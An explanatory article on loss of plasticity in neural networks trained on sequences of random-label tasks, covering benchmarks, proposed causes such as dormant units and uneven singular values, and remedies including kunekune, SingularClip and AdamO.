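Most random-label experiments change the labels once. Researchers who study continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, change them dozens of times. They pick a small set of images and give every image a new random label at the start of each task. The network starts each task with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. A common version uses 1,200 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, 50 tasks and 400 epochs per task. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, credit the test to a 2023 paper by Clare Lyle and colleagues, and credit Saurabh Kumar and colleagues with a set of five benchmarks that includes it.

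Every task is equally hard, because the images stay the same and the labels are always random. If a network does worse on the thirtieth task than on the first, the cause must be how earlier tasks changed its weights or the state of its optimiser. This decline is called loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, since nobody tests the network on old labels.

Lack of capacity can't explain such a decline. Storing the 1,200 random labels takes about 4,000 bits. An MLP with two hidden layers of 100 units has about 318,000 weights on CIFAR-10, so one task needs 0.013 bits per weight. Even the labels of all 50 tasks would need only 0.63 bits per weight, less than the 0.785 that Song and Ye measured in small Transformers.

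The usual score is online accuracy, which depends on how fast a network learns as well as how much. Researchers record the network's accuracy on each batch just before training on it, then average these values over the task. If accuracy rises steadily from 10% to 100% over the first 20 of 400 epochs and then stays there, online accuracy is about 98%. If the rise takes 200 epochs, online accuracy is about 78%, although both networks end the task with every label right.

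### How ordinary networks do

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026), a four-layer MLP was trained on a series of tasks, each of which gave the same MNIST images new random labels. Its training accuracy was 100% at first but had fallen to chance after 50 tasks.

Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, tested MLPs with two hidden layers of 100 units on CIFAR-10 images. They varied the activation function, which turns a unit's weighted sum of inputs into its output. They tried ReLU, leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope (here 0.1) instead of setting them to 0, and ELU, which curves smoothly towards $-1$ on the negative side. An ELU network scored about 97% on the second task and 10% on the eleventh. Over tasks 31 to 50, leaky ReLU networks scored 96.6% with standardised pixel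 values but 72.6% with raw pixels.

The ReLU networks scored 11.3%, about what a network would get by giving every image the most common label among the 1,200. With raw pixels, though, this was hardly a loss of plasticity, because the network had scored only 13% on the first task. By the end of that task, 98.5% of the units in its first layer output 0 for every image.

### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may operate at once:

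- Dormant units. Units that no longer respond to any image, like those in the VGG16 network that learned slowly after one round of random labels, can accumulate over many tasks.
- Growing weights. In networks with normalisation layers, they shrink the relative size of the training steps.
- Collapsing rank. The features in a hidden layer come to vary in only a few directions, which makes it harder for later layers to tell images apart.
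- A stale optimiser. Adam, a common variant of SGD, scales its steps using running averages of past gradients, and after a switch these averages still describe the previous task.

*SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) adds a cause related to rank. The singular values of a weight matrix describe how much it stretches its input in different directions. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.01. A gradient with a component of 1 in each direction passes back through it and comes out with components of 3 and 0.01, so earlier layers receive almost no signal about the second direction. This does little harm while the gradients keep pointing in the same directions, but a new task may need the weakened ones. In a convolutional network trained on a sequence of random-label tasks, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially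 in every layer except the last.

To show that uneven singular values can slow learning, they built networks whose starting weights had the same overall size but more or less uneven singular values. Networks with more uneven values needed more steps to fit a set of MNIST images. Their theorem, which covers two-layer linear networks, gives a minimum learning time that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, so it guarantees a mild slowdown but not the collapse seen in experiments.

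None of these markers reliably predicts how well a network will learn its next tasks. Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, trained a network on 3,000 pairs of ImageNet classes, one pair after another, and compared several markers with accuracy on the following ten tasks. The correlation was 0.034 for dormant units, 0.046 for weight size and 0.073 for distance from the starting weights. It was 0.089 for Cheng's own measure, the size of the gradient on artificial images with random labels drawn from the network's predictions. These correlations leave out any trend over the task sequence, so a marker could still explain the long decline. They also come from training on true labels, not random ones.

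### How a unit's input sinks

Nakatsuka and Kubo propose a four-step chain for networks without normalisation layers. It concerns the preactivation $z$, the weighted sum that goes into a unit's activation function $\varphi$.

1. While the network learns a task, its output layer adapts to the current labels. A unit that is active for an image gets a positive weight towards that image's label. At the next switch, the network confidently gives the old label, which is now usually wrong. Training therefore lowers the output for the old label, partly by lowering the units that support it.
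2. This push reaches the average preactivation through the unit's weights and through its bias. When all the inputs are positive, as with raw pixels, changes to the weights lower $z$ for every image at once. In deeper layers, changes in the earlier layers can also lower it.
3. The preactivation sinks to negative values for most images. How far it sinks depends on the activation function and on how widely $z$ varies from image to image.
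4. The derivative $\varphi'(z)$ multiplies every gradient that passes through the unit. Far below zero it is 0 for ReLU and almost 0 for ELU. For leaky ReLU it is 0.1 for nearly every image, so the unit becomes almost linear. The network then adapts more slowly to new labels.

They derive the first step for a simplified model in which the features stay fixed. Averaged over the old and new random labels, the downward push on a unit is

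$$S = \kappa\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\sum_n K_n\,\varphi'(z_n)\,\varphi(z_n)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $z_n$ is the preactivation for image $n$, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the output layer has adapted to the old labels. The factor $K_n$ is $\mu \cdot x_n + 1$, where $x_n$ is the layer's input for that image and $\mu$ is the average input. The $\mu \cdot x_n$ term comes from the weights and the 1 from the bias. If all 3,072 pixel values were 0.5 in both a CIFAR-10 image and the average input, $\mu \cdot x_n$ would be 768, so with raw pixels nearly all of the push goes through the weights.

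One image shows where the product $\varphi'\varphi$ comes from. Suppose $\kappa = 0.1$ and a ReLU unit outputs 2 for an image whose old label is "frog". The image contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 0.18$ to the unit's output weight for "frog" and $-0.1 \times 0.1 \times 2 = -0.02$ to its weight for each of the other nine classes. When the labels change, the network is certain of "frog", but the new label is equally likely to be any class, so the average error is $+0.9$ for "frog" and $-0.1$ for each other class. Multiplying each error by the image's contribution to the matching weight and summing over classes gives $0.9 \times 0.18 + 9 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.18$, which equals $\kappa(1 - 1/C)\,\varphi$. This is the gradient with respect to the unit's output, and it is positive, so training lowers that output.

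For ReLU, $\varphi'\varphi$ is never negative, so with positive inputs the formula never pushes a unit back up. For leaky ReLU, the product is negative when $z$ is negative. If $z$ follows a normal distribution, the upward and downward pushes balance when its mean is 1.72 standard deviations below zero. For ELU, the balance point is 0.72 standard deviations below zero when the standard deviation is 1 and 10.7 below when it is 16, so units can sink much further when $z$ varies more.

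In saved networks, the formula gave the same direction as the full expected gradient for 90 to 100% of units, except with leaky ReLU, but accounted for only 13 to 60% of the gradient's magnitude.

### Breaking the chain

Nakatsuka and Kubo tested the later steps by intervening on each. The table gives online accuracy on random-label CIFAR-10.

| Network | Intervention | Tasks | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
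| ReLU, raw pixels | Subtract the average from the inputs of every layer | 31–50 | 11.3% | 98.7% |
| ReLU, raw pixels | The same | 181–200 | not reported | 63.0% |
| ReLU, raw pixels | The same, and hold the biases near zero | 181–200 | not reported | 99.0% |
| ELU, standardised pixels | Cap the size of each unit's weights | 31–50 | 10.1% | 86.0% |

Subtracting the averages stops units from sinking through their weights, but over 200 tasks they sank through their biases instead. Networks kept their accuracy over the long run only when both were prevented. The weight cap did not help ReLU networks, as the formula predicts, because ReLU units have no balance point for the cap to hold in place.

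The most direct evidence concerns the last step. The researchers took an ELU network that had lost its plasticity and replaced only the derivative used in training with the one from the same network after its first task. This initially left the outputs unchanged, but accuracy on the next task rose from 10.2% to 57.0%. Giving the early network the later derivative lowered its accuracy from 97.1% to 29.2%. Raising the step size to match the larger gradients did not reproduce the gain. The loss of the derivative therefore causes much of the damage in this network, though 57% is far from a full recovery.

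The comparisons that support this explanation all use Adam, not SGD. Some networks with normalisation layers also lose plasticity on other task sequences, and the interventions sometimes made no difference there. The MLP that collapsed in Liu and Mou's experiment had normalisation layers, so its collapse may have another cause.

### Remedies from 2026

Nakatsuka and Kubo also designed an activation function, kunekune, that bends around zero and has slope 1 far from zero on both sides, so its derivative does not vanish when a unit's preactivations become very negative. The width of the bend follows the spread of the preactivations. Over tasks 31 to 50, networks with kunekune scored 95.7% on raw pixels and 98.7% on standardised ones. The rest of the network needs no change.

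After each task, SingularClip computes the singular values of every layer's weight matrix, raises those below 0.5 to 0.5 and lowers those above 2 to 2. In the matrix with singular values 3 and 0.01, these would become 2 and 0.5, reducing their ratio from 300 to 4. Over 100 random-label tasks, SingularClip outperformed all six alternatives tested, including methods that limit only the largest singular value.

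Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, control all the singular values too, but continuously. Their optimiser, AdamO, adds to each Adam step a pull towards lower values of

$$\sum_i (\sigma_i^2 - 1)^2$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a layer. The pull also acts on dormant units, which get no gradient from the labels. It pushes the weight vectors in a layer towards right angles with one another, so when active units move, dormant ones have to turn as well, and some start responding again. AdamO outperformed its competitors over 200 random-label tasks on CIFAR-10. Neither this comparison nor the one for SingularClip included the other method.

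The tests differ too much to rank the three remedies. Nakatsuka and Kubo trained for 30,000 steps per task, but the SingularClip networks had only 40 steps, or ten epochs. A network that needs 20 epochs to rise steadily from 10% to 100% accuracy would average about 98% in the long test and 33% in the short one. Networks that start each task with useful weights therefore do better in the short test, which is why resetting the weights between tasks did badly on CIFAR-10.

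That result fits the earlier finding that pretraining on random labels often speeds up learning of new random labels. Kastner and colleagues' simpler account, in which the network keeps its features and only reorders the outputs of its last layer, works only if whole classes swap labels. Here, two images that shared a label usually get different ones in the next task.

Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, found that two methods of resetting little-used units stopped accuracy from falling on random-label tasks, but accuracy stayed low. Results also depend on the network. In Liu and Mou's experiments, $\ell_2$ regularisation kept a ResNet-18 near perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while an MLP with the same kind of penalty collapsed on MNIST as fast as one without it.

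### Changing the labels gradually

Liu and Mou object that real environments rarely change all at once. For example, the word "sick" has gained the sense "cool" while keeping the sense "ill". To imitate gradual change, they shifted each label from old to new in small steps, passing through a midpoint where every class is equally likely. If an image changes from "frog" to "ship", its label a quarter of the way through is 55% "frog" and 5% each other class. Three quarters of the way through, it is 55% "ship" and 5% each other class.

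Switching the MNIST network directly from one task to the next caused a large drop in accuracy after 20 tasks. Making each switch in two big steps helped somewhat, and making it in 50 small steps kept accuracy near perfect, with a minor loss after task 35. The test is therefore hard in large part because the switch is abrupt, and a network that fails it may cope with slower change.

The blending is only a loose model of the word "sick", however. The two senses of the word exist side by side, whereas the labels carry no information at the halfway point, so the network has to give up every old answer before it learns a new one. The halfway point may also matter in itself, because a network that gives every class a probability of 10% has an average error of zero at the next switch, which would remove the downward push that Nakatsuka and Kubo describe.

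Liu and Mou's theory doesn't settle the question. It shows that gradient descent can follow a minimum as it moves, assuming that each small change only stretches or rotates the loss as a function of the weights. Stretching and rotating can't change the lowest value of the loss, but blending the labels does, because the lowest possible loss is 0 with definite labels and $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ when all ten classes are equally likely.

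### Random labels and real ones

This test measures only training accuracy, so it can't detect harm to generalisation. Training on random labels just once can lower later test accuracy, even when the network goes on to fit the true training labels perfectly. Rosseau and colleagues therefore ran separate tests on held-out images, using tasks that rearrange the pixels or swap the labels of whole classes. AdamO also did best on these tests, though by a smaller margin on the swapped labels.

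Methods that work on random labels do not always work on real ones. Nakatsuka and Kubo also trained MLPs on a sequence of real CIFAR-100 classes, alternating tasks with five classes and tasks with one. Subtracting the averages and suppressing the biases gave 99.0% on random labels, but on the real classes, networks with these changes scored 6 to 12 points lower than unmodified ones on every five-class task from the third task onwards. The weight cap that kept ELU from failing on random labels lowered its score by two points on the real classes.

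The ranking of activation functions also changed. Late in the real-label sequence, ELU networks scored 64.9%, close to kunekune at 66.7% and far above ReLU at 42.4%, although on random labels ELU had done no better than guessing. The real-label tasks were much shorter, with 780 steps instead of 30,000, and used a smaller step size, so the labels may not account for all of the difference.
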